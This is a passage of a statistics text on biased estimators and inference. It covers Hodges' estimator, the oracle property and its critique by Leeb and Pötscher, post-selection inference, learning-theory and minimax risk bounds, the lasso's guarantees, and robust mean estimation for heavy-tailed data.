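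Joseph Hodges found the standard example of how far apart the two can be, and Lucien Le Cam published it in 1953. Hodges' estimator of a normal mean is the sample mean if that is more than $n^{-1/4}$ from zero, and zero otherwise. This is hard thresholding, with a threshold that shrinks more slowly than the standard error, $n^{-1/2}$. If the true mean is fixed and nonzero, the threshold eventually falls well below its absolute value, and the estimator equals the sample mean. If the true mean is zero, the threshold is $n^{1/4}$ standard errors away, so the estimate is almost always exactly right. In the pointwise limit, Hodges' estimator is therefore never worse than the sample mean, and it has no error when the true mean is zero.

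When $n=10{,}000$, the threshold is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If the true mean is 0.05, the sample mean would have to be five standard errors too high to exceed the threshold, so the estimate is almost always zero. Its squared error is then $0.05^2$, or 25 after multiplying by $n$. The sample mean's squared error, scaled the same way, averages 1 for any true mean and sample size.

For the same true mean of 0.05, the scaled error changes with the sample size as follows:

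| Sample size | Threshold | Scaled error of Hodges' estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 25 |
| 160,000 | 0.050 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 1 |

The scaled error does converge to 1, but only after climbing past 200, and for a true mean closer to zero the peak is higher and occurs at a larger sample size. At $n=10{,}000$, the scaled error is largest, at about 69, when the true mean is about 0.088. This maximum grows without bound as the sample size increases.

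Kernel regression has a milder version of the problem. According to the usual pointwise theory, certain tuning choices should not affect how often a confidence interval contains the true value. *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) points out that in any actual sample they do, because they determine how large the bias can be. In 1971 the statistician Jaroslav Hájek warned that non-uniform limits can have features "not even approximately true for any finite n".

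### The oracle property and its price

Hodges' estimator might have remained a curiosity if model selection had not become so popular. In 2001, Fan and Li introduced SCAD, a penalty that treats small coefficients as the lasso does but does not shrink large ones. They proved that, suitably tuned, it has a property they called the *oracle property*. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (Wu and Zhou, 2016) says that an estimator has this property if the probability that it sets every truly zero coefficient to zero approaches 1, and its estimates of the other coefficients have the same normal limit as if an oracle had revealed in advance which ones were zero. Many later papers extended the property to other penalties and models.

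If analysts could rely on the oracle property, they could select features and then use ordinary intervals, which would solve the problem of this section. Leeb and Pötscher (2004), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, call the property "too good to be true". Both parts of its definition are pointwise limits, and Hodges' estimator satisfies them.

Leeb and Pötscher prove that the first part alone is enough to cause trouble. Call an estimator *sparse* if, for every true coefficient vector $\theta$, it sets all the truly zero coefficients to zero with probability approaching 1. In a linear regression with a fixed number of features and well-behaved errors, every sparse estimator satisfies

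$$\sup_\theta\, E\big[n\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\big] \to \infty,$$

where the supremum is the worst case over all possible truths. The same quantity for least squares settles down to a fixed number.

The proof takes only a few lines. Pick any vector $s$ and suppose the truth is $s/\sqrt n$. Whenever the estimator returns zero for every coefficient, its scaled squared error is exactly $\|s\|^2$, so

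$$\sup_\theta\, E\big[n\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\big] \;\ge\; \|s\|^2\,P_{s/\sqrt n}(\hat\theta=0).$$

Under sparsity, if the truth is zero, the probability of a nonzero estimate approaches 0. But the truths zero and $s/\sqrt n$ remain the same number of standard errors apart as the sample grows, so no test can reliably tell them apart. Any event whose probability approaches 0 under one of them therefore also has probability approaching 0 under the other, a relation called *contiguity*. So the probability on the right-hand side approaches 1, and the worst-case risk eventually exceeds any number below $\|s\|^2$. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily long, the worst-case risk grows without limit.

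For a single normal mean, we can quantify the contiguity step. If an event has probability $\delta$ when the true mean is zero, its probability is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+s)$ when the true mean is $s$ standard errors away. Suppose a sparse estimator returns a nonzero value in only one sample in a million when the true mean is zero. If the true mean is instead three standard errors from zero, the estimator still returns zero at least 96 per cent of the time, so its scaled risk is at least 8.6, compared with 1 for the sample mean.

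Leeb and Pötscher show that the true parameter values at which sparse estimators perform badly lie close to the models these estimators are meant to find, in a neighbourhood that shrinks as the sample grows. Some coefficients there are exactly zero and others are close to zero.

To see how much this matters at realistic sample sizes, Leeb and Pötscher repeated a simulation in which Fan and Li had tested SCAD. Fan and Li had used a regression with eight features and one set of true coefficients, 3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Leeb and Pötscher replaced the five zeros with $\gamma/\sqrt n$ and varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 8. At $\gamma=0$ SCAD beat least squares comfortably, as Fan and Li had found. At the worst value of $\gamma$, least squares was better by a factor of about 2 with 60 observations and about 3 with 960. When they kept the penalty in the range that Fan and Li had used, which is too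 small to guarantee sparsity in the limit, SCAD was still worse by a factor of about 2 over much of the range of $\gamma$, but the factor no longer grew with the sample size.

Pötscher and Leeb argue against defending the oracle property by excluding coefficients so close to zero that they hardly matter. For the normal limit to hold at every remaining true value, the analyst must also exclude some coefficients that are many standard errors from zero, including some that SCAD estimates as nonzero with probability approaching 1. The excluded set would also depend on the sample size and the tuning parameter, which makes it hard to justify as a belief about the world. I find this argument convincing for regressions with a few features, where least squares is available and safe.

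Some theorems allow an analyst to ignore the lasso's selection step and use ordinary least-squares intervals afterwards. The key condition is that many true coefficients are exactly zero, with the number of nonzero ones growing very slowly. Athey and Imbens think this is unlikely to hold exactly in applications, and warn that intervals that ignore selection may contain the true value much less often than the stated confidence level implies.

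Despite these problems, Leeb and Pötscher say explicitly that some shrinkage will usually help when there are many features relative to the sample size. The unbounded worst case comes from setting coefficients to zero too readily, and the James–Stein estimator avoids it.

### Can the analyst estimate the true distribution?

Pötscher and Leeb show that no method can reliably estimate the distribution of a thresholding estimator. This includes the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many resamples of the data and is the usual way to estimate a non-normal distribution and build an interval from it.

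The example with 100 observations and a threshold of 0.2 shows why. Suppose we want the probability that the estimate falls short of the truth by 0.15 or more. If the truth is 0.150, an estimate of zero falls short by exactly 0.15, so the probability is 69 per cent. If the truth is 0.149, an estimate of zero falls short by only 0.149, and the probability is about 0.02 per cent. The standard error is 0.1, so we cannot tell these two truths apart from the data. Any single figure for the probability must therefore be wrong by about 35 percentage points or more for at least one of them.

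The theorem shows that, for any method of estimating the distribution and at any sample size, there are true values close to zero at which the method is wrong by nearly that much at least half the time. Consistent methods, which get the distribution right in the limit at each fixed true value, have a worse uniform guarantee, because their probability of such an error approaches 1 at the worst true value. The result covers the bootstrap and every other form of resampling. Knight and Fu had already noticed the problem for the lasso, where the bootstrap distribution does not converge to a fixed distribution if some true coefficients are zero.

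The two answers differ only because the lump at zero moves past a cut-off, but Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Can One Estimate the Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, show that the result also holds without a lump. They study a coefficient that always stays in the model, while the data decide which *other* features to keep. In the job-training regression, this could be the programme coefficient when the analyst drops marital status and other background features if they look insignificant. The programme coefficient's estimate never has a lump at zero, yet its distribution depends on which features are kept, provided they are correlated with programme participation. No estimator of that distribution is uniformly consistent. The result also holds for selection by Akaike's information criterion, a common score that penalises the number of coefficients.

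Leeb and Pötscher (2006), in *Can One Estimate the Conditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, prove a similar impossibility result for the estimator's distribution across only those samples in which the same model was selected. These theorems are about estimating a distribution and don't rule out valid intervals, since an interval can be wide enough to keep its coverage whatever the true parameter values are.

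### Trees, forests and neural networks

Much less theory exists for the more flexible methods. Athey and Imbens write that even consistency is not straightforward to prove for regression trees, because the fitted function is a step function and so is not smooth.

A tree with a single split shows what the steps do. Suppose the true function is $f(x)=x$ and the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best split is at 0.5, and the two leaf averages are close to 0.25 and 0.75. In any sample, the chosen split falls slightly above or below 0.5. The prediction at $x=0.5$ is therefore close to 0.25 in half of all samples and close to 0.75 in the other half. It is almost never close to the true value of 0.5, and a larger sample only narrows the two peaks of its distribution.

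Trees with more leaves have smaller steps, but the steps stay comparable to the noise in the leaf averages. With 750 cases and a noise variance of 1, the best number of equal leaves was five. Each leaf average then has a standard deviation of 0.08, and the bias for a case at the edge of its leaf is 0.1, or 1.2 standard deviations. The usual interval would contain the truth in 95 per cent of samples for a case in the middle of its leaf, but in 77 per cent for a case at the edge. With eight times as many cases and ten leaves, the bias and the standard deviation both halve, so these percentages stay the same. A real tree would do worse because it also chooses the splits from the data.

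Random forests smooth out the steps, which brings the distribution closer to normal. But because averaging lowers only the variance, the ratio of bias to standard deviation goes up. Suppose the bias of a single tree at some point is half a standard deviation, and averaging cuts the variance to 30 per cent. The same bias is now 0.91 standard deviations, and coverage falls from 92 to 85 per cent even though the predictions have improved. Athey and Imbens describe the predictions of standard forests as "asymptotically bias-dominated". If the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard deviation, coverage gets worse as the data grow and eventually approaches zero. (Stefan Wager and Athey have modified the forest so that its predictions are centred and normal in the limit.)

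Any statement about $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta)$ needs a single true $\theta$, and the weights of a neural network don't have one. Swapping two hidden units, with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. So does flipping the signs of the weights into and out of a unit, if its activation function is symmetric about zero. A network with one layer of ten such units therefore has $10!\times2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent sets of weights. Which of them training finds depends on the random starting point, so the distribution of any one weight over repeated training runs depends on the starting points as much as on the data.

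Linear regression has the same problem when some features are exact combinations of others. Knight and Fu show that in this case, as the penalty shrinks to zero, ridge converges to one of the many coefficient vectors that fit equally well, and the penalty determines which one. If the features are only nearly redundant, the true coefficients are unique, but the estimates approach them more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

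A network's predictions are well defined even though its weights are not, so the argument about weights does not settle whether the prediction at a given $x$ is normal and centred. But penalties and early stopping shrink a network's predictions as they shrink a regression's, and there is no general reason to expect the resulting bias to be small compared with the standard deviation.

### When bias leaves normality intact

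A biased estimator can still give a valid interval. In Knight and Fu's theorem, if the lasso penalty grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, then $\lambda_0=0$ and the lasso has the same limiting normal distribution as least squares. Pötscher and Leeb prove a stronger version for a single mean. If the threshold shrinks faster than the standard error, the thresholded estimate and the sample mean become asymptotically equivalent, uniformly over all true values of the mean.

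The benefit disappears along with the bias, because an estimator that behaves like the sample mean, whatever the true mean, also has the sample mean's risk. If the true mean is zero, the lasso with a threshold of $1/n$ lowers the expected squared error by 15 per cent with 100 observations, when the threshold is a tenth of a standard error. With 10,000 observations, the threshold is a hundredth of a standard error and the reduction is 1.6 per cent.

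Well-tuned ridge regression is a more useful exception, at least when there are few features and their effects are not tiny. For a single mean with noise variance 1, the bias at the best multiplier is $1/(\theta\sqrt n)$ standard deviations. With $\theta=1$ this is 0.1 for 100 observations and 0.01 for 10,000, so the interval is practically correct. The James–Stein estimator behaves similarly, since its correction becomes negligible as the sample grows for any fixed set of true means that differs from the guesses. These results are again pointwise. If the true mean is one standard error from zero, the bias at the best multiplier is one standard deviation at every sample size.

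The exception also fails if the number of features grows with the sample. Suppose there are half as many features as people, and the features are uncorrelated and together explain half of the variation in the outcome. The best ridge penalty then grows in proportion to the sample. For a coefficient of typical size, the bias is 0.71 times the estimate's standard deviation whether there are a thousand people or a million, and the usual 95 per cent interval contains the true value only 89 per cent of the time.

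## What do worst-case risk bounds guarantee, and how are they proved?

A worst-case bound limits only an estimator's total error at a given sample size, so it doesn't require the estimator's distribution to have a known shape and centre, as the 1.96 interval does. A biased method can therefore have a bound as good as an unbiased method's, or better. The bound also holds for every possible truth in a stated class at once, which avoids the non-uniform large-sample limits that make Hodges' estimator look good.

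Theorists prove such bounds in two main forms. In *minimax* theory, the analyst assumes that the truth belongs to some class, such as regression functions that bend only gently, and derives the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can have over that class. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began the second form, statistical learning theory, around 1970, and Leslie Valiant approached it from computer science in 1984. It assumes little more than that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Its bounds hold with high probability, say in 95 per cent of samples, and compare the fitted predictor with the best one in a class that the analyst picks. The comparison is limited to a class because, without assumptions about the truth, no method can come close to the best possible predictor for every distribution.

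### A thousand candidate predictors

The simplest high-probability bound takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose an analyst has $K$ candidate predictors, for example lasso fits with different penalties, and tests them all on $n$ new cases. The loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The true risk of predictor $f$ is $R(f)$, and its average loss on the $n$ cases is $\hat R(f)$. The analyst picks the predictor $\hat f$ with the lowest average loss.

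For any single predictor, $\hat R(f)$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value, whatever the distribution:

$$P\big(|\hat R(f) - R(f)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The analyst needs this to hold for all $K$ predictors together, because the one with the lowest measured loss may simply have been lucky. The *union bound* takes care of that. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any of the $K$ measured errors is off by more than $t$ is at most $2Ke^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

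$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, $t$ is 0.023. So with 95 per cent confidence, every measured error lies within 0.023 of the true one. If $f^*$ is the candidate with the lowest true risk, then

$$R(\hat f) \le \hat R(\hat f) + t \le \hat R(f^*) + t \le R(f^*) + 2t,$$

where the middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest measured error. The chosen predictor is therefore within 0.046 of the best candidate.

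The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so the price of a larger search is low. The last row below uses an example from Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, who counts the ways to select 10 parameters out of 100:

| Candidates | All measured errors within | Chosen predictor within this distance of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0 |
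| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.059 |
| 17 trillion | 0.041 | 0.083 |

The proof holds however the analyst built the candidates, as long as the test cases were not used to build them. The candidates can be biased, and their predictions can have any distribution. For a single predictor, this generality makes the interval only a little wider. A loss between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 10,000 cases the usual normal interval would extend at most 0.0098 in each direction, compared with 0.014 for Hoeffding's.

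### Infinite classes

The proof fails for a linear classifier, because its coefficients can take infinitely many values, which makes $K$ infinite. But on any given set of cases, many different coefficients produce identical predictions. For example, if the rule is "yes if last year's earnings were above $c$" and $n$ people have different earnings, varying $c$ produces only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ conceivable patterns of answers.

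The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how rich a class is in this sense. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The earnings rule has dimension 1, because it can classify one person either way but cannot assign "yes" to the poorer of two people and "no" to the richer. A linear classifier with $p$ features and a constant has dimension $p+1$. When $n \ge d$, a class of dimension $d$ can produce at most $(en/d)^d$ patterns on $n$ cases, which is far fewer than $2^n$ when $n$ is large.

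Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the error on the sample with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size instead of with the true risk. Then only the patterns on $2n$ cases matter, and the union bound works again:

$$P\Big(\sup_f |\hat R(f) - R(f)| > t\Big) \le 4\Big(\frac{2en}{d}\Big)^{d} e^{-nt^2/8}.$$

For a linear classifier with twelve coefficients and 10,000 cases, the 95 per cent bound is $t = 0.29$. This is nearly useless, since random guessing has an error of only 0.5. With a million cases, the bound falls to 0.036. Later proofs have better constants, but the original bound already shows that overfitting can be limited even when a learner searches an infinite class.

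The dimension of a linear classifier depends on the number of features and takes no account of shrinkage. *Rademacher complexity* does, because it measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Give each case a random sign $s_i$, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let $\ell_f(Z_i)$ be the loss of predictor $f$ on case $i$. The complexity is

$$\mathcal R_n = E\Big[\sup_f \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\ell_f(Z_i)\Big].$$

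It is zero for a single fixed predictor and large for a class that can match almost any signs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2\mathcal R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For linear predictors $w^{\mathsf T}x$ with a coefficient vector $w$ of length at most $B$ and features of length at most $L$, the $w$ that best matches the random signs points in the direction of $\sum s_i x_i$. Since the signs are independent, the expected squared length of this vector equals the sum of the squared lengths of the $x_i$, which is at most $nL^2$. The best match is therefore at most $BL/\sqrt n$ on average. The same bound holds for the complexity if the loss never changes faster than the prediction, as with absolute error capped at 1.

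The bound now depends on $B$ instead of the number of features. Ridge regression is equivalent to least squares with a limit $B$ on the length of the coefficient vector, and a stronger ridge penalty means a smaller $B$. With $BL = 1$ and 10,000 cases, the true risk exceeds the measured risk by at most 0.032, with 95 per cent confidence. Halving $B$ reduces this to 0.022. Shrinkage therefore improves the guarantee on overfitting, but it raises the training error if the limit rules out good predictors.

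### Approximation and estimation error

Let $R^*$ be the risk of the best possible predictor and $f_{\mathcal F}$ the best predictor in the chosen class. Then

$$R(\hat f) - R^* = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F}) - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error comes from the class being too small, and no amount of data removes it. The estimation error, also called *excess risk*, comes from picking the wrong member of the class. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error but usually raises the bound on the estimation error. In the table, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 17 trillion raises that bound from 0.046 to 0.083. The larger class therefore has a better overall guarantee only if its best candidate's true error is more than 0.037 below that of the smaller class's best candidate.

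This resembles the bias-variance tradeoff, but approximation error is not the same as bias, as the decision stump example shows. Learning theory bounds only the estimation error. Bounding the approximation error as well requires an assumption about the distribution that generates the data.

### Minimax risk and the cost of dimension

Minimax theory starts from such an assumption. For a class $\Theta$ of possible truths, the minimax risk is

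$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\,\sup_{\theta\in\Theta} E\big[\mathrm{loss}(\hat\theta,\theta)\big].$$

Whether a biased estimator has a lower worst-case risk than an unbiased one can depend on the choice of class. In the single-mean example, the unbiased estimate has variance 1, so its risk is 1 whatever the true mean $\theta$ is. Halving the estimate gives a risk of $0.25 + 0.25\theta^2$. If the analyst knows that $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, halving has a worst-case risk of 0.5, close to the minimax risk of 0.45. If $\theta$ could be any real number, the worst-case risk of halving is infinite, and no estimator has a worst-case risk below 1.

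When an estimator must work for every possible true parameter value, worst-case risk distinguishes good uses of bias from bad ones. The James–Stein estimator has the same worst-case risk as the unbiased estimate and lower risk elsewhere, so its bias is acceptable by this standard. Hodges' estimator fails this standard because its worst-case risk, multiplied by the sample size, grows without limit as the sample size increases.

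For regression functions the usual class contains all functions with $m$ bounded derivatives. Suppose there are $d$ features and the analyst averages the cases within a distance $h$ of $x$ in every direction. The number of such cases is proportional to $nh^d$. With suitable weights the bias is at most proportional to $h^m$, so the risk is at most about

$$Ah^{2m} + \frac{B}{nh^d}.$$

The best $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(2m+d)}$, and the risk at that bandwidth is proportional to $n^{-2m/(2m+d)}$. With one feature and two derivatives this is the $n^{-4/5}$ of ordinary kernel regression. For functions with two bounded derivatives, the rate gets worse quickly as the number of features grows:

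| Features | Risk proportional to | Extra data needed to cut the risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-4/5}$ | 18 times |
| 5 | $n^{-4/9}$ | 178 times |
| 10 | $n^{-2/7}$ | 3,162 times |
| 20 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 1,000,000 times |

A correctly specified linear regression needs ten times the data to cut its mean squared error by a factor of ten, however many features it has. Nonparametric rates are slower when there are many features because a small neighbourhood of $x$ contains hardly any cases. Smoother functions are easier to estimate because the analyst can average over a wider neighbourhood. With 20 features and ten bounded derivatives, a hundred times the data is enough for the same reduction in error.

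These calculations show what one method can do. To prove that a rate is minimax, theorists must also show that no possible estimator does better. Charles Stone did this for smooth regression in the early 1980s. The usual argument uses two functions that differ at a point $x$ but are too similar to distinguish reliably from the data. One is zero everywhere, and the other is zero except for a smooth bump of width $h$ around $x$. To keep $m$ derivatives bounded, the bump can be only about $h^m$ high. Roughly $nh^d$ cases lie under it, so the total squared signal is about $nh^d\cdot h^{2m}$. If that is no larger than the noise variance, no test can reliably detect the bump. Any estimate at $x$ must then miss by at least half the bump's height for one of the two functions, in a substantial share of samples. The widest undetectable bump has $h$ proportional to $n^{-1/(2m+d)}$, as the best bandwidth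 does, so this lower bound on the error shrinks at the same rate as the method's error.

### The lasso with more features than cases

With hundreds or thousands of features, smoothness alone is too weak an assumption for a useful guarantee. The lasso has a far better guarantee under *sparsity*, the assumption that only $s$ of the $p$ coefficients are nonzero. *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, 2008) proves such a bound, again using the union bound.

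Suppose the linear model is correct, the errors are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and each feature's squares average 1. The lasso minimises the mean squared residual plus $2\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$. Let $\Delta$ be the error $\hat\beta-\beta$ and $\Delta_J$ the part of it that belongs to the $s$ truly nonzero coefficients. The penalty has to be large enough to suppress noise. For each feature, the average product of the feature and the errors is normal with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If

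$$\lambda = A\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{n}},$$

the union bound over the $p$ features shows that all these averages are below $\lambda/2$ in size, with probability at least $1-p^{1-A^2/8}$.

The lasso's criterion is no higher at $\hat\beta$ than at the true $\beta$. Writing that out and using the limit on the noise gives

$$\frac1n\|X\Delta\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\Delta_j| \le 4\lambda\sum_{j\in J}|\Delta_j|.$$

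So the errors on the truly zero coefficients add up to at most three times those on the others. The remaining condition concerns the features. The *restricted eigenvalue* $\kappa$ is the smallest possible value of $\|X\Delta\|/(\sqrt n\,\|\Delta_J\|)$ over errors of this kind, for any set $J$ of up to $s$ coefficients, and it must be positive. The sum on the right is at most $\sqrt s\,\|\Delta_J\|$, hence at most $\sqrt s\,\|X\Delta\|/(\sqrt n\,\kappa)$. Substituting and squaring gives

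$$\frac1n\|X\Delta\|^2 \le \frac{16A^2}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{s\sigma^2\ln p}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the average squared prediction error, apart from noise, at the training features. The bound holds even when there are more features than cases and least squares has no unique solution. It fails if two features are identical, because $\kappa$ is then zero and we can't tell from the data which one matters. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, $\kappa^2$ is at most 0.19, which makes the bound at least five times as large as with uncorrelated features.

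The result is attractive because the bound grows with $s\ln p$, whereas the average squared error of least squares, $\sigma^2p/n$, grows with $p$. With 10,000 cases, 1,000 features and 10 nonzero coefficients, $s\ln p$ is 69, about a fourteenth of $p$. But the bound also includes a large constant. For 95 per cent confidence, $16A^2$ has to be about 183, so the bound is $1.27\sigma^2$ even when $\kappa$ has its largest possible value of 1, while the expected error of least squares is only $0.1\sigma^2$. The bound correctly describes how the lasso's error grows with $s$ and $p$, but an analyst can't use it to choose between the two methods on these data.

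No other method can improve much on the rate. *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over $\ell_q$-balls* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2009) proves that, under suitable conditions on the features, the minimax risk is of order $s\sigma^2\ln(p/s)/n$. The proof of the lower bound uses a very large set of sparse coefficient vectors in place of the two truths in the bump argument. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose $s$ features out of $p$ is roughly $s\ln(p/s)$, and by *Fano's inequality*, a result from information theory, no estimator can reliably identify the right vector unless the data carry at least about that much information.

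Raskutti and colleagues also show that a least-squares search over all models with $s$ features reaches this rate for prediction without any restricted eigenvalue condition. However, choosing 10 features out of 100 this way requires comparing 17 trillion models. An ordinary computer can fit the lasso, but the lasso needs stronger conditions on the features.

Real coefficients are rarely exactly zero, and true functions are rarely linear. Bickel and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, an *oracle inequality*, in which the true function $f$ can have any shape. With high probability, and for any $a > 0$, the lasso's average squared error is at most

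$$(1+a)\min_\beta\Big\{\|f_\beta-f\|_n^2 + C_a\,\frac{\sigma^2\,s(\beta)\ln p}{\kappa^2 n}\Big\},$$

where $\|f_\beta-f\|_n^2$ is the average squared gap between the linear function with coefficients $\beta$ and the truth, $s(\beta)$ is the number of nonzero coefficients, the minimum covers all sufficiently sparse $\beta$, and $C_a$ depends on $a$ and on the penalty. The "oracle" is someone who knows the truth but must describe it with a few features. The two terms are an approximation error and an estimation error, and the lasso comes close to the best balance between them without knowing what that balance is.

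### Heavy-tailed data

Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, but squared errors in earnings have no obvious bound. For data with extreme values, like the earnings in the job-training experiment, a biased estimator can have a far better guarantee than the sample mean, even when estimating a single quantity.

Suppose the analyst knows only that the observations are independent with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sample mean differs from $\mu$ by $t$ standard errors or more with probability at most $1/t^2$. To guarantee a probability of at most 0.001, $t$ has to be about 31.6. If the data were normal, 3.3 standard errors would be enough.

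Catoni proves that the figure of 31.6 is almost impossible to improve for the sample mean. In his worst case for 1,000 observations, each observation has a one-in-a-million chance of being extreme and is otherwise zero. An extreme value is $1000\sigma$ or $-1000\sigma$ with equal probability, so the mean is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2$. About one sample in a thousand contains an extreme value, and the sample mean is then off by $\sigma$, which is 31.6 standard errors.

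An analyst may well need a failure probability as low as 0.001, because comparing 50 predictors with 95 per cent overall confidence requires that probability for each one. With 1,000 predictors, the required probability falls to 0.00005, and the sample mean's guarantee widens to 141 standard errors.

The sample mean is the value $y$ that solves $\sum(X_i-y)=0$. Catoni's estimator solves $\sum\psi(\alpha(X_i-y))=0$ instead, where

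$$\psi(x) = \ln\big(1+x+x^2/2\big)\quad\text{for } x\ge0, \qquad \psi(-x)=-\psi(x).$$

$\psi(x)$ is almost equal to $x$ near zero, so ordinary observations count almost as they do in the sample mean. It grows only logarithmically for large $x$, so extreme observations count for much less. In the sample with one value of $1000\sigma$, setting $\alpha$ for a failure probability of 0.001 reduces that value's contribution from 122 to 9. The estimate's error is then 2.3 standard errors instead of 31.6.

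Catoni's estimator is biased when the data are skewed, because it damps the long tail more than the short one. Still, for every distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, its error exceeds about 3.9 standard errors with probability at most 0.001, and about 4.6 with probability at most 0.00005. No estimator can guarantee less than 3.3 standard errors at 0.001, because Catoni also shows that no estimator improves on the sample mean when the data are normal. His estimator requires the variance or an upper limit on it. He has another version for unknown variance, with a bound roughly twice as large.

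The *median of means* does not require the analyst to know the variance. The analyst splits the data at random into $k$ equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) give a short proof of its error bound in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average lies within two of its own standard errors of $\mu$ with probability at least three-quarters. The median can be further off only if at least half of the group averages are, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of this is at most $e^{-k/8}$. For a failure probability of 0.001, the analyst needs 56 groups. The error bound of two group standard errors then equals about 15 standard errors of the full sample mean, which is about half the sample mean's own bound but nearly four times Catoni's.

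Lugosi and Mendelson also analyse a kind of trimmed mean in which the amount of bias is explicit. The analyst uses half of the data to choose an upper and a lower cut-off, moves any value in the other half that lies beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, and averages the results. At a failure probability of 0.001, their bound on the error is 38 standard errors of the full sample mean, which is slightly worse than the sample mean's own bound. Up to two-thirds of the 38 is due to bias. At 0.0001 the bound is 43, compared with 100 for the sample mean. The trimmed mean's bound grows only with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ as the failure probability $\delta$ shrinks, so it must eventually be the lower of the two, but how small $\delta$ must be depends on the constants.

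These improvements depend on the criterion. The sample mean is already minimax under expected squared error, because its risk is $\sigma^2/n$ for every distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and no estimator has a lower worst-case risk even when the data are normal. Lugosi and Mendelson consider this criterion potentially misleading when an estimator is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. The analyst must also choose the failure probability in advance, since it determines the number of groups or the value of $\alpha$. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that no single estimator can have guarantees of this quality at every confidence level when finite variance is the only assumption.

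A paper from December 2025 describes many of these methods as shrinkage. Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025), in *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, start from a rough estimate $\hat\kappa$ of the mean, such as the median of a separate sample, and correct it:

$$\hat\mu = \hat\kappa + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (X_i-\hat\kappa)\,w\big(\hat\alpha|X_i-\hat\kappa|\big).$$

The weight $w$ is 1 for an observation equal to $\hat\kappa$ and falls toward zero with distance from it. The scale $\hat\alpha$ is computed from the data so that the weights add up to $n-\eta$. The estimate is the sample mean when $\eta=0$ and $\hat\kappa$ when $\eta=n$. The theorem uses $\eta=\ln(4/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. For $\delta=0.001$, $\eta$ is about 8.3, so the estimator removes the equivalent of about eight observations however large the sample is.

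Catão and colleagues bound the bias and the sampling variation separately, and then prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total error is at most

$$C_w\,(\sigma + r)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $r$ is a high-probability limit on the error of $\hat\kappa$. The starting estimate can therefore be poor. The median of a skewed distribution does not approach the mean as the sample grows, but it is never more than one standard deviation away, so using it raises the bound by only a constant factor. The paper leaves $C_w$ unspecified, so nobody can convert the result into a number of standard errors to set beside Catoni's.

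They also show that, for a fixed $\eta$ and under a condition slightly stronger than finite variance, the estimator has the same normal limit as the sample mean. Bias here improves the worst-case guarantee and leaves the usual confidence interval valid in large samples. But the limit is pointwise, meaning that the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows, and Catoni notes that the sample mean's weaknesses disappear in that setting.

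### Intervals, constants and typical cases

A policymaker who wants to know the effect of a training programme learns little from a bound on total prediction error. Bickel and colleagues also bound the sum of the absolute errors in the lasso's coefficients, and an analyst could use that as a limit on the error in each one. In the example with 10,000 cases, 1,000 features and 10 nonzero coefficients, the resulting interval would extend at least $14\sigma$ in each direction. That is about 700 times as wide as the ordinary least-squares interval, which extends about $0.02\sigma$ in each direction if the features are uncorrelated. The bound also depends on $\sigma$ and $s$, which the analyst does not know. Catoni has the same problem when estimating a single mean. If the variance is finite but otherwise unknown, he can prove that his estimator is accurate, but it is impossible to compute a confidence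 interval from the data.

Upper bounds also rank methods poorly. One method may have a smaller bound than another only because someone found a better proof for it. A matching lower bound shows that no method has a better rate, but the errors of two methods with the same rate can still differ by a factor of ten on real data.

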